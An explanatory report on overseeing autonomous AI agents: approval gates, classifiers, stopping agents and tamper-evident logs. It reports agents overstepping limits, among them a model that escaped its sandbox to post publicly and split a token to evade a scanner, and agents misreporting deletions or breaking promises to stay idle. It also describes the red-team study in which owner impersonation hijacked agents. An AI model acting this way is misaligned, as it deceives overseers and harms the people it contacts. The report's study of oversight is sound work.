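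Small servers also have few people to screen applications. Willison quotes Aphyr, a forum operator who strongly suspected that a spam campaign was using a language model to write plausible applications to Mastodon servers. Aphyr did not have the time or emotional energy to keep screening these out, knowing that a wrong decision could cut a real person off from a small community. A captcha or a trap in the application form reduces that work, but it can't make exceptions for declared bots, because applicants have not declared anything at that stage.

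If a form let bots skip the captcha by ticking a box to declare themselves, spammers would tick it too, because doing so takes no effort. A declaration helps a platform only if it comes with something else, such as a person who is answerable for the account or a strict limit on how much it can post. Some of Schneier's readers suggested charging bots a tiny fee or making them solve a computing puzzle. Either would mainly discourage people who send millions of messages.

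After registration, an operator's incentive to declare a bot depends on how the platform treats the bots it finds. If removal is equally damaging to declared and undeclared bots, the operator does better to hide the bot whenever the platform removes a smaller share of undeclared bots than of declared ones. A server that bans all generative AI accounts removes nearly all declared bots once moderators act on the label, while the share of undeclared bots it removes depends on how well moderators can spot them. A server that welcomes labelled bots may remove almost none of them, so declaring is the better choice there.

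X prohibits hiding a bot's identity, which should raise the rate at which it removes unlabelled bots. Its 42,000 removals would be good evidence of how that rate compares with the rate for labelled bots if X also published how many of the removed accounts carried the "Automated" label and how many labelled accounts it did not remove. The News International reports only the total number of removals.

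Tenner's argument is therefore strongest against outright bans, under which an honest agent is easier to remove than a dishonest one. A community may still reasonably want no AI accounts at all, and Andy itself calls mastodon.social's policy coherent. An operator who wants to run a labelled agent can open the account themselves on a service that accepts bots and put their own name on the profile, which is simpler than what Tenner's operator did.

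## How operators approve, steer and stop an agent

Operators usually control an agent by giving it rules, withholding access, approving its actions in advance, or watching it and stepping in. The AI Village has tried several of these methods since April 2025, and it restricted messages to strangers only after one such message had caused a public row.

### Outreach at the AI Village

From April to August 2025, anyone watching the Village could instruct the agents by writing in its group chat. Binksmith says that viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. The early agents needed help because they were so bad at using a computer. Once newer models could work independently, Sage closed the chat to viewers to be fairly confident that the agents' strategies were their own. Outsiders can still email them suggestions, although the agents often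 don't read their email.

Closing the chat did not limit whom the agents could contact. That autumn, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks. According to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, most of the emails contained factual errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails presumably reached nobody. The page now has "attempted to send" where an earlier version, which Willison quotes, had "sent". Sage did not restrict outreach at that point.

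On Christmas Day, Sage told the agents to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank well-known programmers. At 10:14 it emailed Anders Hejlsberg, who designed the language C#; at 10:28, Guido van Rossum, who created Python; and at 10:43, Rob Pike, whose address it had found in the public record of a code change on GitHub. GPT-5.2 sent a thank-you note to The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, and added that no reply was needed.

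Pike posted the email on Bluesky with a furious response about the resources that AI consumes and about a machine thanking him for striving for simpler software. Willison's reconstruction from the Village's logs shows that the agent had been reporting its progress on the email for almost six minutes before announcing that it had been sent, so someone watching live could have stopped it.

Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, both in a new line in their prompts and in a message. Binksmith told Willison that the agents were complying. He conceded that Sage should probably have done this sooner, when the agents started emailing organisations during an earlier goal about reducing poverty.

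Sage later introduced an approval gate. Before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for people, an agent must use a tool called "request outreach approval" and specify the recipient and the content. Sage approves the request if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated this value or failed to consider it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote to them first, or to contact AIs outside the Village.

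Sage otherwise steers the agents very little, sending one to four messages a week. It steps in to fix technical faults or explain something it forgot to put in the prompt. It sometimes corrects agents that have misread their goal, but often lets them carry on to see what they do.

### Whether an agent should contact strangers

Willison thinks AI Digest missed the point by focusing on the errors in the autumn emails. He writes that agents will obviously make mistakes, but the real problem is that their operators let them email strangers without human review. He believes that taking up a stranger's time should remain a human decision.

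Binksmith argues that the agents need real-world access because there is no other way to test them on tasks such as organising an event. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, quotes him as saying it is "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents approach open-ended goals. Binksmith also expected the Christmas emails to waste very little of anyone's time.

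He is probably right about the time, at least for one project, because people can delete a thank-you note in seconds. But if thousands of operators reasoned the same way, a well-known programmer could receive such notes every day. Pike objected to receiving thanks from a machine at all, not to losing time, so a human check of the facts in the email would not have resolved his objection.

Some of Binksmith's examples also need less access than others. A merchandise shop can serve customers who come to it, while an agent organising an event usually has to write to venues and possible guests. Researchers could study some outreach by recruiting people who agree to receive it. They would learn whom an agent chooses to contact and what it writes, but not much about how strangers react when they aren't expecting to be contacted.

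With the approval gate, a person decides whether each message goes out, which is most of what Willison asked for. The gate's usefulness depends on how well that person judges what recipients will value. Binksmith admitted that people had reacted more negatively to the Christmas emails than Sage would have predicted, and Sage now has to make a similar prediction for each request. The gate also changes what Sage can observe, because agents that have to ask permission may stop trying, as Luna did when it filled its memory with rules against bothering anyone.

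### What enforces each control

| Control | Example | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A line in the prompt against unsolicited email | The model's compliance | The agent misreads the rule or gives another goal priority |
| Missing credential | No email account or payment card | The outside service, which refuses access | The agent opens another account or finds a password |
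| Approval gate | A person must accept each message | Software, if the agent has no other way to send messages; otherwise the model's compliance | The agent goes round the gate, or the reviewer approves carelessly |
| Monitoring afterwards | A person reads the logs | Nothing, until somebody intervenes | The message has already gone out |

The Village's gate depends mostly on the model's compliance. The tool passes a request to Sage, but the agent can send the email whatever the answer, because it has its own Gmail account and a browser. If Sage refuses, the scaffold prompts the agent not to go ahead. An agent that mistakes a message for a reply, or decides that a website is not really meant for people, won't make a request.

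Sage could enforce the gate by taking away the agent's Gmail login and putting the email credentials on a separate machine. The agent would submit a draft, and software on that machine would send it once a person approved it. The software should send exactly the text the person saw. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for one message and send another.

That would secure one email account, but an agent with an open browser has other ways to reach people. It could register for free webmail, as Willison pointed out, fill in a contact form, or comment on somebody's code. To prevent this, the operator would need a firewall that the agent cannot change to restrict which websites its computer can reach. It is hard to let an agent read the web without letting it write, because websites use forms for searches as well as messages. A short list of permitted sites would work better but would rule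 out much of what the Village was set up to observe.

A gate that relies on compliance can therefore be a reasonable choice for Sage, whose agents, by Binksmith's account, accepted the email ban at once. It gives little protection if somebody manipulates an agent, or if an agent pursues its goal persistently enough to look for a way around it.

### How much there is to read

If 15 agents each run for 20 hours a week and make two requests an hour, they will make 600 requests a week, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each will need ten hours. The request rate is an assumption, but the number of agents and the weekly hours are close to AI Village's when Binksmith described it. The Village has since extended its schedule to eight hours each weekday, which would double the load to 1,200 requests and 20 hours of reading.

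In one minute, a reviewer can read a short email and judge its tone, but can't also check the facts or confirm that the address belongs to the right person, which is where the autumn emails mostly failed. At five minutes each, the original 600 requests would take 50 hours to review, more than a full-time working week.

The easiest way to reduce the load is to limit the number of requests. If each agent could make five a week, the reviewer would have 75 to read, which would take just over six hours at five minutes each. The agents would also have to choose which messages were worth sending, although Sage's experience suggests they would not choose very well.

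### How carefully people approve

Most of the evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, the program asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

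Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the difference, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight, because users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, and a count of interruptions doesn't show how many serious mistakes users missed.

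Anthropic also looked at almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and because it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, Anthropic treats 73% as an upper limit. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%).

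We can learn little from these averages about agents like ALMA. Anthropic could not link separate actions into sessions, so it could not tell which ones came from agents that had been running for weeks. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before they release it. An outreach gate has to catch irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 actions.

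Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested whether people notice dangerous commands in approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Once per session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

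Anthropic ran this experiment to support a change to its own product, which now lets a program approve most actions. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but none of their own code was at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Real users do approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of these prompts are for harmless commands, and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too.

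The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Plans come up less often than single commands, and people usually have their own ideas about what they want built. In another analysis, Anthropic found that users make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. A request to email a particular person resembles a plan more than a command, so Sage's reviewers may read it properly, though they are less likely to do so with the last of 600 requests.

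Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and benefits from less friction, but its experiment supports the argument. A reviewer is more likely to notice a bad request if requests are rare and each concerns something important.

### Programs that approve actions

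A classifier, a model that judges each proposed action as safe or unsafe, replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a tired human reviewer behind the classifier would have helped very little.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that can block an agent's actions. The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the web pages the agent has read, which might contain hidden instructions. A fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reasons about whether to block it.

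In Anthropic's tests, an early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated an earlier statement by the user as permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

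This method compares an action with what a person asked for, which is a problem for agents with vague goals or none. ALMA's developer never gave it a task, and the email to Pike was a fair interpretation of "random acts of kindness". A classifier that checked only whether the agent was following its instructions would probably have let that email through. For outreach, it would need a separate rule, such as blocking every first message to a stranger until a person approves it.

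### Whose orders the agents followed

Approval also depends on the agent or its software knowing who may give it. The six OpenClaw agents at Bau Lab often got this wrong. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break them. Four of the agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and unrestricted use of the command line. Its operator, whom the study calls the owner, and other people could message it on the chat service Discord.

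The agents did most of what other people asked, unless the request looked obviously harmful. A researcher who claimed to be short of time got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis supplied it with the number included.

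Impersonating the owner gave even more control over the agent. One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash detected that the permanent user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and let the researcher reassign administrative access. In a later test, another researcher posed as Chris and told Ash to spread an invented accusation against a named person, and Ash emailed it to all its contacts.

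A different researcher gained control more gradually, by suggesting that Ash help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit, in its memory. The researcher then added rules as "holidays" on which Ash should behave in a particular way. Ash refused about half the time, so the researcher reworded the rules until it complied. Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

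Chris, the real owner of the agent Ash, could still overrule everyone else. After Ash had published researchers' names without their consent, one of them pressed it for ever larger concessions until it agreed to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but each time it replied to the next person who addressed it, because it had no way to ignore a message. When Chris told Ash that the server belonged to it and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone, Ash immediately agreed to stay. Ash's readiness to obey Chris also made impersonating him very useful.

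The agents resisted some attacks. They refused to forge an email's sender, alter stored emails, or pass on hidden instructions to other agents. Two agents also rejected an email claiming that their owner's accounts had been hijacked, but they checked the claim by messaging the owner's Discord account, which a hijacker would have controlled.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often failures happen. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly, so a more cautious operator would avoid some of these attacks. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used their heartbeats to start anything. The study does show that an operator should not rely on the model to identify who the operator is. Ordinary software can check a permanent user ID or require a login before it accepts an approval,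 and a persuasive message won't change the result.

### Stopping an agent

Several parties can stop an agent, but each can stop only part of what it has set in motion.

| Action | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The operator shuts down the scaffold | The agent's loop and its heartbeat | Scripts the agent has started, and anything it runs elsewhere |
| The host switches off the machine | Everything on that machine | Websites and jobs on other machines |
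| The model provider blocks the account | Model calls through that account | Scripts that need no model, or an agent that can switch providers |
| A platform suspends the agent's account | Posts from that account | The agent itself and its other accounts |

The people an agent contacts can't approve, steer or stop it. They can complain to a platform, or to the operator if they know who that is, and then wait for one of them to act. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun left it running for six days after the post that made it notorious.

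Telling an agent to stop is the weakest method, since it is only another instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly promised the other Village agents that it would stay inactive and then started work again. An operator also cannot rely on an agent's report that it has finished or deleted something. Ash once claimed to have deleted an email containing a secret by resetting its email account, but it had only disabled the email program on its own machine. Its owner found the message still on the provider's server.

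Background jobs are easy to overlook. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. Such scripts make no model calls, so they would keep running after the agent reached its spending cap. In another test, Ash and an agent called Flux had instructions to answer each other's messages, and they talked for about an hour before ending the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going.

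To stop an agent completely, an operator should therefore look for running programs and scheduled jobs as well as closing the scaffold. Cancelling the agent's passwords and access tokens helps with anything the operator has missed, because a forgotten script can't post to an account it can no longer open. The Village's agents also put websites online through Cloudflare, and these would stay up even after Sage switched off every agent's computer.

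Even after an agent stops, its sent emails stay in people's inboxes, and copies of its posts may survive deletion. Only the operator can deal with the agent's unfinished commitments, by reading its recent messages and telling people that it has stopped.

Operators can also stop an agent too hastily. The owner of Ash and Flux once took Flux down in a panic because he thought the two were caught in an endless conversation. He later learned that a user had been prompting them every few messages. A pause that keeps the agent's files intact gives the operator time to find out what is happening and is easier to reverse if the alarm was false.

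Software can pause an agent automatically. If Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, the program shuts down. Anyone adapting this for an OpenClaw agent would have to make sure that the next heartbeat didn't restart the agent.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

In 2026 OpenAI stopped its staff from using a model designed to work alone for very long periods, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one evaluation, the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit them on GitHub.

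The model followed the contest's rules by posting its result to the public GitHub project, a step earlier models had given up on. Its sandbox (an isolated environment meant to block outside access) should have prevented this, but the model found a weakness after an hour. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. One of them came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did little harm because it only revealed a good idea, but private data could have spread just as quickly.

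On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it because its code contained an authentication token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and had its program rejoin them when it ran. It stated that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI argues that checking actions one at a time can miss this kind of behaviour, because each step may look acceptable even when the whole sequence does not.

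After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also made the sessions easier for users to inspect. The main addition was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting round a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if there is nothing wrong.

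OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving figures, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only some low-severity ones. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. The command did no damage because it timed out, so its low severity rating is partly due to luck. Another was an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' computing environments.

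OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The same month, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a different internal evaluation. Better monitoring of one model's users had evidently not been enough to protect outsiders from the company's other systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the break-in added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

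A private operator could adapt the same kind of monitor. An OpenClaw agent might spread a sequence of actions over dozens of heartbeats, so the monitor would have to read the records of earlier sessions as well as the current one. Somebody also has to respond to the monitor's alerts. If the operator is asleep, the agent should stay paused until morning, even if that means missing a deadline.

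## What is logged and whether the log can be trusted

Anyone who reviews an agent's past sessions depends on records made at the time. An agent's trace is the ordered record of its prompts, outputs, tool calls and results. Developers keep traces mostly to find bugs, and a trace that is good enough for debugging may not be enough to settle a dispute about why an agent sent an email or whether anyone approved it.

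### What a useful entry contains

The table shows an invented log entry for an email that an agent sent to a museum after a person approved the message. For each field, the table also lists the questions that would be hard to answer without it.

| Field | Entry | Hard to answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 October 2026, 09:41:07 UTC | Whether the email came before or after a complaint or a new rule |
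| Model and version | Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the provider's version code | Whether a change of model explains a change in behaviour |
| Instructions in force | Copies of the prompt and identity file as they stood at 09:41 | Whether the operator had forbidden such emails, or the agent had deleted the rule |
| Input | An email from the museum at 09:38 | Whether the museum wrote first, and whether its email contained hidden instructions |
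| Tool call | Send email to press@example.org, with the full text | Who received what |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message and gave it an ID | Whether the email went out at all |
| Cost | $0.095 for 40,000 tokens read and 1,500 written | Which actions used up the budget |
| Approval | J. Weber, 09:40:52, for this recipient and text | Whether a person accepted this exact message, and who it was |

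Some proposed formats would allow a log to show that an agent sent an email without showing who received it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points to a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum fields include the action the agent requested, but not details such as the email's recipient.

The approval field is only as reliable as the software that fills it in. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's own chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. That entry shows little more than that something happened in the chat window under that user's account. The software that enforces an approval gate should therefore write this field, and the agent should have no way to change it.

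A log should also include failed and refused actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the second attempt, nobody can tell whether the agent was doing ordinary work or looking for a way round the rule.

The agent's own explanation is also worth keeping, but only as an unverified claim. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, a page about the Village data that researchers can request, warns that agents sometimes misreport what happened and recommends checking their screenshots.

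### Where the records are

| Place | Who controls it | What it can hold | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The operator, and the agent if it can edit the files | Every field in the entry above | Until someone deletes it or gives up the machine |
| Model provider | The provider | Text going into and out of the model, the model version and the token count | As long as the provider's policy and the customer's contract allow |
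| Platform | The platform | The message or post, the account and its log-ins | As long as the platform's policy allows, which may be longer than the post stays visible |
| Public page | The operator | Whatever the operator publishes | Until the operator takes it down, although other people may have copies |

Only the scaffold can easily keep a complete record, but that record is also the one the operator can most easily change. Other records are less complete but can confirm parts of it. For example, the recipient of an email has a copy that neither the agent nor the operator can edit. Investigators may also be able to trace an unknown operator through provider and platform records, if they request them before they expire.

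### Reconstructing the email to Rob Pike

Willison's search for the Village's thank-you email to Rob Pike shows how much an outsider can learn from a public page. He couldn't easily find the email in the daily replays on the Village's website, but his browser's developer tools showed that the page was loading what looked like full transcripts as JSON, a text format for structured data.

Willison used his own command-line program, shot-scraper, to open the replay page, wait ten seconds for everything to load, and save every request and response in one file. Claude Code wrote him a script to split up the file, and a text search found Pike's name. He then had Claude Code extract the relevant records and put them in order. They include four messages that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on 25 December 2025:

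| Time (UTC) | What the agent reported |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | It had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, and had typed it into the "To" field. |
| 18:39:29 | It had typed the subject but not the body. |
| 18:42:26 | It had typed six paragraphs but had not checked them or clicked "Send". The Sent folder held 58 emails. |
| 18:43:34 | It had sent the email, and the Sent folder held 59. |

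The sequence shows that the agent looked up the address itself and wrote the email over several computer sessions, resuming each time where it had stopped. None of the messages Willison published contains an instruction from a person to write to Pike. The messages also show that the agent was already considering whom to thank next.

All four messages, including the count of sent emails, are the agent's own account. Pike's copy is independent evidence. His screenshot shows 5:43 a.m., which is 18:43 UTC if the clock was 11 hours ahead of UTC, as Sydney's is in December. The chat messages don't include the exact prompt the model received, and they can't show whether anyone at Sage was watching.

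Saving the file also gave Willison a copy that Sage could not alter. If Sage had later edited the replay, Willison could have shown the difference.

### The dataset for researchers

In 2026 AI Digest released a nearly complete export of the Village's database on Hugging Face. It contains about 1.14 million turns of computer use with screenshots, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memories that the agents wrote. AI Digest adds new data roughly every week.

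People who want the data must describe what they plan to do with it, and AI Digest reviews each request by hand. They also have to agree to four conditions:

- They will not train AI systems on the data without written permission.
- They will not try to re-identify anyone.
- They will cite the source.
- They will tell AI Digest about anything they publish.

The export leaves out the raw logs of model calls, which contain the exact prompts, though AI Digest may give these logs to vetted researchers. Without them, a researcher can't read the full instructions an agent had at a given moment. A dated list of changes to the prompts, tools and memory system partly makes up for this and helps researchers avoid mistaking a change in the scaffold for a change in the agents.

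Outsiders' personal data has limited protection. AI Digest removed the accounts of the website's viewers and replaced a small number of screenshots that contained personal information. It also redacted passwords and access keys, but does not guarantee it found them all. It left almost everything else unchanged, so the data could still include a stranger's email to an agent. That person's privacy would then depend mainly on AI Digest's choice of researchers and on their promise not to identify anyone.

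### How a tamper-evident log works

Researchers who receive the Village data have to trust that Sage has not changed it. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable by linking the entries with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

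h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash of entry i, and h(i−1) is the hash of the entry before it. The first entry has no predecessor, so it needs a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS" as this value and SHA-256, a common hash function, as H. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

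| i | Entry | h(i−1) | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:38 Received an email from the museum | GENESIS | 7c1a |
| 2 | 09:41 Sent an email to press@example.org | 7c1a | e40f |
| 3 | 09:45 Ended the session | e40f | 2b96 |

Suppose the operator later changes the recipient in entry 2. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash gets 91d3 instead of e40f. If the operator replaces e40f with 91d3, entry 2 looks correct, but entry 3 no longer matches because its hash was based on e40f. The operator can recompute entry 3's hash too, which gives 5ac8. The whole chain then passes the check, and only someone who kept the old final hash, 2b96, can detect the change. The operator could also delete entry 3, which would leave a valid chain of two entries.

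When the hashes that link log entries depend on a secret key, it is harder for anyone without the key to change the log undetected. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of such a chain. The software detected all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries, but the simulated attacker never had the key. An operator who has the key can rebuild the chain without leaving a trace.

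*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log run by the operator still requires trust in the operator, even if the software only lets the operator add entries. Somebody else therefore needs to hold a copy of the log or at least its latest hash. This could be a timestamping service, a public log or another organisation. A full copy is better evidence, because it shows what the original contained and survives if the operator loses the log. A hash can only show that something has changed, but the holder cannot read people's emails from it.

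The operator should send out a new hash often. If it sends one every hour, it can still rewrite up to an hour of entries before anyone else holds a hash covering them.

### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects an entry only after the scaffold has written it, so it can't show that the entry was true or that the scaffold recorded every action. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with aider, a program that runs a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

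Logs can also be wrong when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, another widely used scaffold, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also left out replies that contained a tool call with an argument it didn't accept. Dai and colleagues found that these problems had left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although the remaining entries looked complete and orderly.

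Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked people and models to identify the altered ones. The best model caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. People, judged by the majority of three readers per record, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the scaffold and the model, as well as the programs that ran and the files that changed. They kept this record where the scaffold couldn't alter it. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, which the operator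 could not have changed, also matched the second record exactly.

The experiments used coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well this would work for an agent that clicks through websites for months. The second record also has gaps. For example, it records a run's final tool output only as a success or failure code, because the scaffold never sends that output back to the model.

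The idea is still practical for a small deployment, because an operator who already sends model calls through a separate machine to enforce a spending cap could keep the second record there. But few operators will get a second record by default. Dai and colleagues looked at 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Language models made these judgements from the source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16.

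### What it takes to check an operator's claim

Zhao applies the same reasoning to public claims such as "a person approves every external email". To make such a claim checkable, an operator must specify the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. An auditor can then find that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are insufficient to settle it.

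A claim that every email was approved is much easier to contradict than to support. One email that clearly went out without approval contradicts it, but to support it the auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the log. In another of Zhao's invented cases, the agent's signed log is intact and contains three emails, but the firm's mail server has delivered four. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so Zhao calls it undecidable.

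To support a claim that it approves every first email to a stranger, Sage could compare its approvals with Google's record of the emails the agents sent. That record would not include messages sent through contact forms or other email services, so Sage would have to limit the claim to the Village's own email accounts. ALMA's developer would find it harder to prove that nobody prompted the agent to wait until morning. The provider's copy of the prompts would help, but it couldn't rule out that someone had edited a memory file beforehand.

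### What auditing requires and costs

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability means that somebody can determine whether an agent followed the rules and who is responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. Willison's search was a small audit, and Sage's public transcripts had made the Village auditable enough for him to do it.

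Nian and colleagues argue that no agent can be accountable unless it can be audited, and support this with results from three of their own tools. One scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent, and reported 617 security findings. It rated 269 critical, and 64% of the total involved tools that accept unchecked input from a model. They reason that software with basic security gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure logging, and only 134 findings were in its highest confidence category.

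A program called Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and adds a signed entry to a hash chain. Over 1,000 calls, this took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than about 23 milliseconds. A model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to reply, so an operator would hardly notice the delay. The measurements don't cover the cost of storing the log or the time people spend reading it.

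The third set of experiments tested what an auditor can recover when the log is missing. Four to six agents each wrote part of a text, while software slightly adjusted each agent's word choices according to a secret key. An auditor with the key could later assign 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, the method scored only 21.5% to 24.5% on a separate measure of how often it identified the agent, though other methods scored at most 4.2%. The method has to be in place before the agents start writing. It also recovers only who wrote which passage, so it could not replace a missing record of where an email went.

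This evidence covers separate parts of an audit. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done a complete audit of a deployed agent, and that nobody outside their group has repeated the work. Their scale for record integrity ranks a signed hash chain highest, but the experiments with aider show that an intact chain can contain false entries.

### Proposals for a common format

A common log format would let the same software check logs from different scaffolds. *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026), the AgentLedger draft, proposes a signed receipt for every action. Each receipt includes the time, the tool, and hashes of the input, the result, the policy in force and the previous receipt. If a policy check refuses an action, the software must store a receipt of the refusal before doing anything else.

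The design has weak points. A receipt contains a hash of an email but not the email itself, so it can confirm a copy that somebody already has but can't reveal an unknown recipient. In the draft's sequence, the software stores the receipt for an allowed action only after the action has finished, so a crash between the two steps could leave a sent email without a receipt. Dembowski also acknowledges that anyone with the signing key and access to the file can rewrite the whole chain, and suggests publishing hashes elsewhere or having a separate service also sign each receipt.

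AgentLedger is one person's proposal, not an IETF standard. Dembowski submitted it as an Internet-Draft, a working document that is valid for at most six months, and it expires on 22 October 2026. Competing proposals include *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which describes another hash-chained format, and *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted in September. An operator can borrow ideas from any of these drafts, but following one does not mean that a log meets an accepted standard.

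### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, which are those for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and those that are part of certain regulated products. The main requirement, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, is that such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. This applies from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for the products.

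Two further articles of the EU AI Act cover how long logs must be kept. Providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes the same minimum for deployers. Authorities can demand the logs from a provider, as datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains, but these articles don't give someone who received an unwanted email a right to see them.

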